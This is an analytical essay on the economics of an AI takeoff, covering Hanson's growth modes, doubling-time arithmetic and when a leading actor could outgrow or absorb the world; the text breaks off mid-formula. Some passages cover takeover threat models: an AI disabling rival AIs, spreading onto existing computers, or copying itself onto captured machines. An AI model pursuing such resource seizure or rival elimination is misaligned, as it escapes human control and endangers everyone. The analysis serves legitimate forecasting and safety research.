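# The Gap Between Growth Modes and the Conditions for a Fast AI Takeoff

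## Growth modes, doubling times and takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which the influence of artificial intelligence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Researchers who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last and whether one company or country could go through it while everyone else stayed roughly where they were. Both disagreements are partly about economic growth. World product, the total output of the world economy, has grown at very different rates over human history. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it grew steadily within a few long periods, each far faster than the one before. If AI starts another such period, it matters who enters it first and how long the rest of the world takes to follow.

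### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. If a town harvests 100 tonnes of grain and the harvest grows by 5% a year, it reaches 105 tonnes after one year and a little over 110 after two, because the second 5% applies to a larger harvest. It reaches 200 tonnes after about 14 years, 400 after about 28 and 800 after about 42. The doubling time stays at about 14 years however large the harvest becomes. For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

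Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. Measuring growth in doublings makes it easier to compare eras whose growth rates differ enormously. A growth mode is a long period in which an economy grows at a roughly steady rate, so each mode has its own doubling time.

### Hunting, farming and industry

The main attempt to measure such modes is Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Because there are no records of world output for ancient times, Hanson started from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who took old population estimates and inferred income per head from how fast population was growing. The inference has some basis, because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, as Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out, so growth in output before then was mostly growth in population. Hanson replaced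 De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which came from a single 1960 source, with newer estimates that draw on genetic evidence. These put the population at about ten thousand in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points.

The recent end of the series also involves a judgement call. DeLong (1998) multiplied output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. That factor equals two doublings, a sizable share of the total Hanson credits to industry.

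Hanson fitted two models to these data, and later writers often quote numbers from both without saying which is which. The simpler model is a sum of four exponentials. Each mode is a separate economy that grows at its own constant rate from the beginning, and world product is their total, so the largest economy at any time sets the pace of overall growth. Roodman (2020) observes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that, under this model, the farming and industrial economies already existed two million years ago but were too small to notice.

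The four-term sum fits well, with an average error of 1.8%. Three of its terms correspond to the familiar modes of hunting, farming and industry, but the fourth is an extra mode that doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson suspected that it was needed only because a plain sum cannot describe a slow changeover from farming to industry.

So Hanson tried combining the modes with a formula economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the old mode's contribution and y the new one's, combined output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When the power a equals 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is large, the modes are substitutes. Output is then close to the larger of x and y, so the new mode hardly matters until it overtakes the old one, and then it abruptly dominates. When a is below 1, the modes are complements, so each makes the other more productive and the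 economy moves gradually from the old growth rate to the new. With this formula Hanson needed only three modes, and the average error was 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time (four-term sum) | Doublings of world product (four-term sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Doublings of world product (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 8.7 | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 7.5 | 909 years | 7.6 |
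| Unnamed | 58 years | 3.2 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | over 6.3 by 2000 | 6.3 years | over 9.2 by 2000 |

The CES fit gives a power of 2.4 for the arrival of farming. Farming substituted for hunting, plausibly because the two competed for the same land and people. The power for the arrival of industry is only 0.094, as industry complemented farming. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factory technology was used in farming.

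The formula also shows that the change to industry was slow relative to industry's own doubling time. The combined economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight takes about 4.4 divided by the product of a and the difference between the two rates to rise from 10% to 90%. With Hanson's numbers, this is about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry, or fewer than three farming doubling times and nearly seventy industrial ones.

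The two doubling times for industry differ because the CES fit puts the halfway point of the industrial transition in 2020, so in 2000 the world was still growing at a blend of the farming and industrial rates. That blend doubles output in about 14 years, close to the 15 years of the four-term sum. Fifteen years is roughly the doubling time in De Long's data for the late twentieth century, and 6.3 years is the CES fit's doubling time once the transition is complete.

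A doubling every 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, which has not happened. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, whereas the CES fit implies a doubling in about 13 years. De Long's allowance for new goods might explain some of that difference but, at an average of 0.7% a year, not all of it. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also objects that the 12% growth has not appeared, and adds that a model with eight free parameters is almost certain to fit a noisy series. The essay's defender answers that industry reached different countries at different times, and that this is why the model gives the strange date of 2020. Some economists doubt that there are separate modes and see a single superexponential rise, in which the growth rate keeps increasing. Of the two figures, 15 years is the safer description of the present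 economy.

### Forecasts of the next mode

Hanson then asked what would follow if another jump resembled one of the earlier ones. In the CES fit, each mode doubled between about 145 and 245 times as fast as its predecessor. (This counts the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting.) Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The four-term sum gives a much wider range, from about three weeks to four years, because the unnamed 58-year mode splits the industrial jump into two small ones. Hanson preferred the CES numbers.

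Hanson's public estimates have varied within this range. His first announcement, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave one month to four years. The abstract of his later revision gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years". The best-known version is in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article for engineers, *Economics Of The Singularity*, which takes the past speed-ups as 60-fold and 250-fold and concludes that the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But the article starts from a doubling time of 15 years, which gives three months and three weeks when divided by 60 and 250. Starting from 6.3 years gives roughly a week to a month, so the famous range matches the CES fit rather than the article's own figures, though the slip does not matter much to the argument.

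When a reader asked how an economy could double in a month, the economist Arnold Kling replied at Econlib (2008) that every month it would produce twice as much real stuff. At that rate, output would grow about four thousandfold in a year.

Hanson suggests that machines able to do most human mental work could cause the next jump in growth. An innovation confined to farming, energy or transport affects too small a part of the economy. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly all of it. Factories could also produce these machines far faster than parents and schools can raise and train workers.

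The date of the next jump is much less certain than its size. World product doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming, and on the CES fit it has already doubled more than nine times under industry. By that count the jump is overdue, and Hanson's sample dates for it are 1976 and 1996. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Hanson checked both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES fit predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. Yet its estimate of industry's final doubling time barely moved, from 6.4 years to 6.3. This is mildly reassuring about the method, although the world economy has still not grown that fast.

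J. Storrs Hall, who writes on nanotechnology and AI, accepts the growth modes but not the forecast. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he objects that constant jump factors lead to an infinite economy in finite time. If every mode lasts ten doublings and every jump is 60-fold, industry lasts 150 years, the next mode two and a half years and the one after that about two weeks. An endless series of modes then fits into less than 153 years. Hall prefers factors that shrink. Farming brought a speed-up of about 250 and industry one of about 60, roughly a quarter as much, so the next should be about 15, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one.

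Hall has a second reason for expecting a doubling time of a year. The number of scientific papers was already doubling every 15 years in the 1700s, long before the economy did, and he takes this as a sign that growth in information precedes growth in production. Today's counterpart is computing, where various measures double in about a year. He expects the economy to grow by 70% to 100% a year after a transition of about a decade.

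Hall is right that the jumps cannot continue at a constant factor forever. His one-year figure is less certain, because it extends a trend through only two points, one of which depends on the choice of fit. The CES doubling times give factors of about 246 and 144. If the factor shrinks again in the same proportion, the next one is about 84, which would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to about four weeks, within Hanson's range. Hanson's own sample is hardly larger. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sees no strong reason why successive modes should follow any pattern, and accepts the extrapolation only as a best guess. The record seems compatible with a doubling time anywhere from a week to a few years, if a new mode comes at all. Even the slow end of that range would be a drastic change. Hanson notes that a mode with a two-year doubling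 time would double twenty times in forty years, a millionfold increase.

### Intelligence explosion and takeoff

None of these forecasts requires machines to become much cleverer than people. Hanson says that machines able to do most mental tasks about as well as humans would be enough. The term "intelligence explosion" is more specific and refers to a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI systems improve AI. One advance yields a system good enough to help find the next, which yields a better system, and so on. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as reinvestment and examines how much further intelligence a given amount of intelligence can produce. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the returns are good enough. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that the idea depends on implausible assumptions about growth.

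Takeoff is the broader term, and people measure its speed in different ways. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it in calendar time, from when a system is roughly as capable as a human to when it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses world output instead, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same rule to the past, checking whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and one probable case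 in the six thousand years before, around the beginnings of agriculture. The industrial revolution was not such a case, so it was slow by Christiano's standard. Hanson's next mode would probably be fast. In the 2008 article, the economy goes from its first noticeable departure from trend to doubling every year within three years, which leaves little room for a complete four-year doubling beforehand.

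We can infer little about how local a takeoff is from how fast it is. A takeoff is local when one project, company or country pulls far ahead of everyone else, and global when the whole economy speeds up more or less together. Discussions often conflate speed with locality, so "fast takeoff" suggests a single machine in a basement taking over the world. Hanson's position shows why the two should be separated. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a reference list of the competing usages, puts his view under "slow" takeoff, in quotation marks, but notes that he expects output to double within months. He rejects the claim that takeoff will be local. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which compares several takeoff scenarios, Hanson's combines a doubling time of weeks to months with AI that is spread across many actors.

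On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes the "local explosion" that he finds implausible. In this scenario, a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that a single human can usually beat, and within weeks that machine is strong enough to take over the world. He grants that smarter machines may greatly speed up growth and that the growth may be uneven, but he doubts that it could be that uneven.

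How much a fast-growing company's share of world output rises depends on how fast the rest of the world grows. Suppose a company produces 1% of world output and begins to double its output every month. If the rest of the world also doubles every month, the company still has a 1% share a year later, though world output is about four thousand times larger. If the rest of the world keeps doubling every 15 years, the company produces more than everyone else combined before the end of the seventh month.

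## The condition: the wait for the next jump against the time to bring in the world

If one company's output doubles every month while everyone else's doubles every 15 years, other firms will copy it, buy from it or hire its staff, and eventually most of the world will be growing at the new rate. But the company might find a still faster way to grow before that happens. Whether the explosion stays local depends largely on which comes first.

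A local jump happens when one company, country or bloc enters a faster growth mode before the rest of the world. The gap between modes is the time from one local jump to the same leader's next one. The co-option time is how long it takes to bring most of the world's resources, such as its workers, factories, energy and computers, into the new mode. An explosion runs ahead locally when the gap between modes is short relative to the co-option time. If the gap is six months and co-option takes five years, the leader starts on a second new mode while nearly everyone else is still in the old one. If those times were swapped, the world would grow at the leader's rate for most of the time before the next jump.

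Nobody appears to have stated the condition in quite this form. It combines Hanson's growth modes with the debate over whether a takeoff would be local, and several similar ideas appear in that debate. In 2008 Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps nearly all of the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. In the posts, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson asks what could make such a plan credible and doubts that anything would. UberTool goes through many rounds of improvement before outsiders get the tools, but Hanson does not compare the length of a round with the time outsiders need.

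Yudkowsky comes closer to comparing durations. He argues that if a simple trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, the runner-up would be unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds, though he says that even he does not find the example plausible. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one agent might come to control everything, has the wording closest to this condition. It argues that if AI advances spread through markets, anyone with capital can repeat the leader's success, unless returns accelerate so quickly that one agent acquires most economic resources before its competitors can adjust. This compares how quickly the leader gains resources with how quickly competitors adjust, but it does not involve a second jump.

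### The premises

The argument for a local explosion by this route has four premises:

1. One actor can make a local jump.
2. Further jumps are available after it.
3. The leader can make the next jump with the resources it already holds.
4. Everyone else takes longer to join the new mode than the leader takes to jump again.

If all four hold, the leader leaves the first new mode before most of the world has entered it. If the same happens at the following jump, the leader moves further ahead each time.

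History gives some support to the idea that a jump can be local, although the pioneer may not gain the most. Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, points out that Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders. So the industrial jump was local to a region that shared knowledge and trade, and the leader in an AI takeoff could likewise be a group of allied countries. There might also be no leader, because, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes, even an intelligence explosion could speed up everyone's progress uniformly.

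The condition requires further jumps, because if the first jump is also the last, the gap never ends and the world has unlimited time to join. In Hanson's data, the completed modes lasted between seven and nine doublings, so a mode that doubled output every month might last less than a year. That would be a very short gap, but the estimate is based on only two completed modes.

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion needs a similar assumption. *Superintelligence 6* lists the steps in Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, and one is that improvement does not get much harder between "crossover" and superintelligence. Crossover is the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. If improvement does get much harder soon after the first jump, the leader stalls and the others have time to catch up.

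The premise about resources links the two durations. If the next jump requires most of the world's chip factories or power stations, the leader must first gain the use of them, and the gap cannot be shorter than the time this takes. A local chain of jumps is possible only if each jump requires few enough resources for the leader to make it alone.

Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks better algorithms will matter more than better chips, and that an AI would rather spread onto existing computers than wait for new factories. But he takes seriously the objection that experiments and machinery are slow compared with rewriting a program, so an AI could spend much of its time waiting for physical results. He replies that an AI able to predict protein structures by thought alone might soon develop molecular nanotechnology, and with it much faster machinery. The objection looks somewhat stronger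 now than it did in 2013, because DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted a great many protein structures without nanotechnology following, although no superintelligence existed to use the results.

The most disputed premise is that the rest of the world would be slow to join a new growth mode, where "slow" is relative to the gap before the next jump. Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes the opposing view, which he does not share, that growth would be spread across many projects, as in the industrial revolution, with trade and stolen technology keeping the others only slightly behind. But even if the whole world adopted a new mode within a year, which would be extremely fast by historical standards, that would be far too slow to keep up with a leader that jumped again after a month.

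A leader can also pull away without moving in jumps, in which case the contest is between rates instead of waiting times. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc whose technology changes smoothly. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI. Meanwhile, knowledge spreads to the follower and the leader's market fills up, which both tend to close the gap. The leader's advantage grows without limit if the feedback between quality and use is stronger than these two forces, and otherwise it fades. At one illustrative rate of diffusion, half of a technology gap would disappear in about five years if nothing else affected it.

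### Three cases

In a hypothetical example, a country produces 1% of world product, which doubles every 15 years. The country then enters a mode in which its own output doubles every year. The rest of the world joins at an even pace, moving 18% of its resources into the new mode each year, so that 90% of them are there after five years, which is the co-option time. *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on Hanson's blog, also estimates that the world economy would take roughly five years to change modes, on the grounds that earlier changes took less than a quarter of the previous doubling time.

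The cases differ only in the gap. In each, the country's second jump takes it to a doubling time of one month, and nobody else makes that jump during the following year.

| At the moment of the second jump | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 5 years | Gap of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rest of the world's resources in the first new mode | 9% | 90% | 100% |
| World product, as a multiple of its starting level | 1.04 | 5.7 | about 180,000 |
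| Leader's share of world product | 1.4% | 5.6% | 5.7% |

If the second jump comes six months after the first, world product rises by 4% in those six months instead of a little over 2%, which might pass for an ordinary boom. After the second jump, it rises by 12% in three months and by 71% in the next three. A year after the first jump, world product has doubled, and the leader accounts for 45% of it. National output figures usually come out about a month after a quarter ends. By the time the figures for that last quarter are published, the leader's share is 62%, and more than four fifths of the rest of the world's resources are still in the old mode.

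With a gap of five years, the observer sees a worldwide boom. World product grows by 12% in the first year and then by 26%, 42%, 59% and 78% over the next four years. Nearly everyone takes part, and the leader's share stays below 6%. Small differences in timing matter because the wait for the next jump equals the time needed to bring in the world. If the second jump came a year earlier, 28% of the rest of the world's resources would still be in the old mode.

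With a gap of 20 years, the first five years look the same, and then output doubles every year for well over a decade. Physical limits would surely prevent the resulting 180,000-fold increase. Being first raises the leader's share almost sixfold, to 5.7%, where it stays from the time everyone has joined until the second jump.

Under Paul Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the six-month case is fast and the other two are slow. How much warning an observer gets depends on the growth rate of the small, fast-growing part of the economy. In a calculation from the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI output triples every year and is simply added to human output. Total output then first doubles within a year as AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, and the economy has already more than doubled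 over the preceding four years. AI output takes a little over four years to grow from 1% to 100% of human output at that pace, but less than seven months if it doubles every month.

The second jump can still be dangerous with either of the two longer gaps. If nobody else could follow, a leader with 5.6% or 5.7% of world product and a monthly doubling time would outproduce everyone else within five months. That is quicker than in the six-month case, because the leader starts from a larger share. So at each jump, the wait for the next one has to be compared again with the time needed to bring in the world.

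With a longer gap between jumps, the whole world has time to enter the first new mode. Many actors then have the tools that lead to the second, and one of them may get there before the original leader. The assumption that nobody follows for a year is believable when hardly anyone else has made the first jump, but much less so after the whole world has worked with the same methods for 20 years.

### The gap, the growth rates and the lead

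The gap between two growth modes is the time between their arrivals, which is separate from the difference in their growth rates. On Hanson's preferred fit, industry eventually grows more than a hundred times as fast as farming, but it arrived thousands of years after farming did. An AI developer might instead make a series of small jumps a few weeks apart, each raising its growth rate by only a third.

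The difference in growth rates determines how quickly the leader outgrows the rest, while the gap determines how long the rest have to join before the leader jumps again. A country that starts with 1% of world product needs about seven months to overtake everyone else combined if its output doubles every month, but about 50 years if it doubles every five years. In the slower case, it could still run ahead by jumping again soon, but its economy would stay much smaller than the rest of the world's for a long time.

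Lead time is how far the leader is ahead of the next actor, while co-option time is how long it takes to bring in most of the world's resources. Suppose two AI companies are a month apart and everyone else needs five years to join them. The lead time is one month, but if both companies jump again after six months, the explosion is still local, with two participants. The closeness of the top companies, which some people cite as proof that a takeoff cannot be local, shows only that it would probably not be confined to one company.

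The same lead time produces a larger lead in output when growth is faster. Coefficient Giving compares this to the Tour de France, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance when riders reach a descent, even if they all pedal equally hard. A one-year lead puts an actor about 5% ahead when output doubles every 15 years. It makes the leader twice as large as its follower when output doubles every year, and about four thousand times as large when output doubles every month. The comparison comes from a study of poorer countries that adopt AI late. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

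A lead can therefore shrink in calendar time and still matter more. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a scenario in which AI companies stop publishing their innovations while continuing to benefit from public research. Spying, sales and leaks cut the best project's lead from a year to six months, but progress is by then so fast that six months is equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the industrial revolution.

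In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson considers a different possibility, that the time before others find similar innovations is a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If that fraction is a quarter, the leader is about 19% ahead in every mode, whether output doubles in 15 years or in a month. The scenario with the six-month lead requires catching up to stay slow even when everything else has become fast. Catching up might stay slow where it depends on building things or getting permission, but this seems less likely where it depends on copying software.

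A long enough lead could also settle a conflict without a second jump. *The polarity problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models an AI that tries to disable its later rivals for good. It succeeds if it can prepare an attack in less time than the next AI's lag plus the time that AI needs to prepare a defence. In one example, the average attack takes 30 units of time, the defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, and the chance that a single AI prevails is about 0.3%. With an attack time of 6 and a lag of 60, a single AI is almost certain to prevail.

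The simple model assumes that both AIs take the same time to become capable of attacking, so that time cancels out of the comparison. The speed of growth therefore matters only if it affects the lag or the time needed for attack and defence. An actor could fail the condition about gaps and still win such a conflict, or get far ahead economically and never attack anyone.

### Absorption and diffusion

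The co-option time as used so far covers two processes with opposite effects on who is in control. In absorption, the leader outgrows other groups, or buys or seizes their resources. In diffusion, others adopt the new mode and keep control of what they have. Hanson describes a historical shift from absorption toward diffusion. When groups cannot share information, a useful innovation spreads mainly because those who have it displace those who do not. As sharing gets easier, displacement declines.

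Outgrowing is the least dramatic form of absorption because it takes nothing from anyone. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the example of industrialists who began with far less wealth than the landowners but had investments that earned higher returns and were much easier to expand. The industrialists soon overtook the landowners, whose share of total wealth could fall even if they kept all their land.

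Seizing resources is usually a poor way to grow. *Paths to singleton* explains that conquest uses up a lot of resources, and that the most valuable resource is often the conquered people, whose work the conqueror may lose. This might be less of a problem for an AI, which could copy itself onto captured computers and use them at once. But the computers' owners could respond by making them useless to a conqueror.

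Diffusion happens through leaks, imitation and sales, and it may speed up as it goes. *Economic Transformation, Population Growth and the Long-Run World Income Distribution* (Chamon and Kremer, 2006) models a world economy in which poor countries' chances to develop depend on trade with advanced ones. Each country that becomes advanced is a new trading partner for those still waiting, so later ones join faster. In the model, this speed-up happens only if population is not growing much faster in the poor countries than in the rich ones.

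It is hard to classify the case where the leader rents out its AI as a service. *Paths to singleton* treats this as similar to selling the technology, because a rich rival could use the service to build its own AI. That seems right if the leader allows it and the rival has time to finish. But a customer that would fall back to the old growth rate if the leader withdrew the service has not really joined the new mode independently. Its factories may be growing at the new rate, but the leader has a good deal of control over them.

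The condition gives the wrong answer when the new mode absorbs the world's resources quickly. Suppose a country with 1% of world product begins to double its output every month. No other country can adopt its methods for five years, and its own next jump is three years away. After ten months, world product has grown elevenfold and the country produces 91% of it. Most of the world's resources are now in the new mode, so the co-option time was ten months, and the gap between jumps is more than three times as long. Read literally, the condition implies that the country does not get far ahead of the rest of the world, but it has done so after a single jump.

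It is a mistake to use the same co-option time for both the speed of world growth and locality. World product grows at the same speed whether a new factory belongs to the leader or to someone who copied the leader, so the speed of world growth depends on how long co-option takes by the quicker route, or by both together. Locality depends only on how long diffusion takes, because absorption makes the world change sooner but leaves control with the leader.

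A more careful condition therefore compares the diffusion time with two other durations. The explosion stays local if diffusion takes longer than the gap between modes, or longer than the leader needs to absorb most of the world's resources. In the earlier cases, diffusion took five years. A leader with a one-year doubling time and 1% of world product would have needed about seven years to outgrow the rest even if nobody had copied it. Diffusion would have finished first, so only a short gap between modes could have kept the explosion local. With monthly doublings, the leader needs about seven months, and diffusion has to take less time than that to keep the explosion from staying local, however far off the next jump is.

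It also matters who receives the new methods. Yudkowsky points out that a takeoff could be global among AI systems, with many of them trading improvements, and still exclude people, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. If the methods spread among machines but not to people, people keep control of resources only to the extent that they control the machines.

An elevenfold rise in world product in ten months could come from an explosion that spread by diffusion or from one in which the leader absorbed everything, so the leader's share of the total would be far more informative. That share stays near 6% in the slower cases above and reaches 91% here.

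## The condition in numbers

These calculations are illustrations, not forecasts. They treat an economy as a single quantity that grows when its owner reinvests, and they leave out war, law and shortages of particular materials. Even so, they show that some variables matter much more than others.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Suppose a leader starts with a share s of the world's resources and doubles them every D years, while everyone else's resources stay the same. After t years the leader has s × 2^(t/D) and the others still have 1 − s. The leader matches all of them combined after

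t = D × log2((1 − s)/s)

where log2 of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1. A leader with 25% of the world's resources, roughly the United States' share of world output, needs 1.6 doublings. A leader with 1% needs 6.6, and one with 0.1% needs 10.

Fast growth can make up for a small starting size. A company with 0.1% of the world's resources that doubles them every month overtakes everyone else combined in ten months, while a country with 25% that doubles them every year needs 19 months.

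If the rest of the world also grows, with a doubling time of R years, the formula becomes

t = log2((1 − s)/s) / (1/D − 1/R)

Ordinary growth elsewhere barely delays the leader. If the rest of the world doubles every 15 years (R = 15), a leader that doubles every year takes 7% longer to overtake it than if it were static, and one that doubles every month takes less than 1% longer. The delay is much longer if the others adopt even a slightly inferior version of the new methods. A leader that starts with 1% of the total and doubles every 30 days needs about 200 days to overtake a static world, but about six years if the others double every 33 days.

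Tom Davidson does a similar calculation for a single company in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The company has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, against roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months before a rival catches up. The formula gives 8.6 doublings, so its capital must double about once a month. Davidson would bet against capital doubling that fast immediately after AI reaches human level, when he expects it to double about once a year. He later added that it becomes more plausible if a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips, comes first.

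### Jumping again before outgrowing the rest

If a growth mode lasts n doublings, the leader's next jump comes after n × D years. That is sooner than outgrowth only if n is smaller than log2((1 − s)/s), which is the same as

s < 1/(1 + 2^n)

The condition does not include the doubling time, so faster growth does not affect whether the leader outgrows a static world before it jumps to another growth mode. Hanson's two completed modes lasted between 7.5 and 8.9 doublings, depending on the fit. For the jump to come first, the leader must start with less than about 0.5% of the world's resources if n is 7.5, or less than about 0.2% if n is 8.9. Any large country is far above both thresholds, so it would outgrow a static world first. Davidson's company, with 0.25%, is between the two thresholds.

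Once others can adopt the new mode, the explosion stays local if diffusion takes longer than D times the smaller of n and log2((1 − s)/s). For a diffusion time of five years, the table gives the longest doubling time at which the explosion still stays local.

| Leader's starting share | Doublings needed to match the rest | Slowest doubling time, with no second jump | Slowest doubling time, with a second jump after 7.5 doublings |
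|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 0.25% | 8.6 | 7 months | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 months | 8 months |

A second jump after 7.5 doublings helps only very small leaders, and only slightly. The wait between jumps decides the outcome only if the leader's growth modes are far shorter than Hanson's. For example, a country that doubles its output yearly and jumps again after six months completes only half a doubling between jumps (n = 0.5). In that case, any leader with less than 41% of the world's resources would jump again before it could outgrow the rest of the world.

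We can't tell from Hanson's figures whether a leader's modes would be that short, because the figures cover the whole world. Hanson counts a mode's doublings by comparing world product at the end of the mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. If the rest of the world isn't growing, world product has not quite doubled when the leader's output catches up with everyone else's. So if the next jump came only after world product had doubled 7.5 times, any leader would outgrow the rest of the world first, however small it was at the start. If the jump depends on the leader's own technology instead, it could come after half a doubling or after fifty. No country has ever gone through a whole growth mode alone, so there is no historical record to estimate this from.

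One of Hanson's suggestions about the timing of new growth modes is that a mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant of this, the number of chances to discover the next mode is proportional to the size of the economy, which puts a small leader at a disadvantage. A leader that starts with 1% of world output produces only about 18% of all output between its first jump and the moment it draws level with the rest of the world, whatever its doubling time. Under this variant, the odds are more than four to one that any jump in that period happens somewhere else. A leader with far better AI researchers might beat those odds, but its advantage would then come from the quality of its research, not the size of its economy.

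### What a lead is worth

When two actors are on the same exponential path and one is L years ahead, the leader's output is 2^(L/D) times the other's, where D is the doubling time in years. If everyone else's output stays flat for six months and they then all enter the leader's growth mode at once, both sides grow at the same rate from then on and the leader's share of total output stays constant.

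| Doubling time | Value of a six-month lead | Leader's lasting share, starting from 1% | Leader's lasting share, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.4% | 32% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 39% | 96% |
| 1 week | 67 million times | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, so a two-year head start would mean four times the production. He finds that if the economy reinvested only half of what it made, its output would double every 20 months, and the same head start would mean 2.3 times the production.

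The figure for weekly doubling should not be taken literally. World output was about $74 trillion in 2019, according to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A business that grew by a factor of 67 million in six months could start with little more than $1 million in annual output and end up outproducing the rest of the world. It would have to double 26 times in a row without running short of land, metal, electricity or customers, and some limit would slow it down long before then.

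### Growth without separate jumps

Hanson's modes have constant growth rates with jumps between them, but growth might instead be superexponential and speed up continuously, with each doubling shorter than the last. Davidson illustrates this with the curve

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant. Output has doubled when the bottom of the fraction has fallen to 1/2, quadrupled when it has fallen to 1/4, and grown eightfold at 1/8. The first doubling therefore takes 1/(2kY0) years, the second 1/(4kY0) and the third 1/(8kY0). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because the growth rate on this curve is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. All the doublings together take only twice as long as the first, and at that point the curve becomes vertical.

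The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed a mechanism in 1985 that would produce this pattern, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) recounts it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers. When they succeed, they run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and in this model computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

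A follower on the same curve with a fixed time lag falls further behind in output. If the leader has u years left until its curve becomes vertical, its output is proportional to 1/u. A follower that lags by L years has u + L years left, so the leader's output is 1 + L/u times the follower's. The table uses Solomonoff's timings and a lag of six months.

| Time since the start | Leader's output | Length of the next doubling | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
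|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 years | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 1 year | 1.25 |
| 3 years | 4 | 6 months | 1.5 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 3 months | 2 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 6 weeks | 3 |
| 3 years 10½ months | 32 | 3 weeks | 5 |

A smooth curve has no jumps, but we can measure how long the growth rate takes to rise by a given factor. Hanson's jumps sped growth up one or two hundredfold. On this curve, a hundredfold speed-up always takes 99% of the time left. Starting from a two-year doubling time, the leader needs almost four years for its first hundredfold speed-up and two weeks for the next. The leader's waits eventually become shorter than any fixed time the rest of the world needs to join, so a co-option time that looks short at the beginning can prove too long.

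The result depends on the lag staying fixed. Suppose instead that the follower's lag shrinks so that it always equals the leader's next doubling time. When the leader has u years left, that doubling time is u/2, so the follower has 1.5u years left and the leader's output stays at exactly 1.5 times the follower's. If the lag is always four times the leader's next doubling time, the leader's output stays at three times the follower's, which is still far from domination. Followers can keep up with superexponential growth if copying speeds up as much as discovery does.

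The halving of each doubling time is special to this curve. Economists often use a more general law, in which A is some measure of technology or AI capability and its rate of increase is

dA/dt = k × A^r

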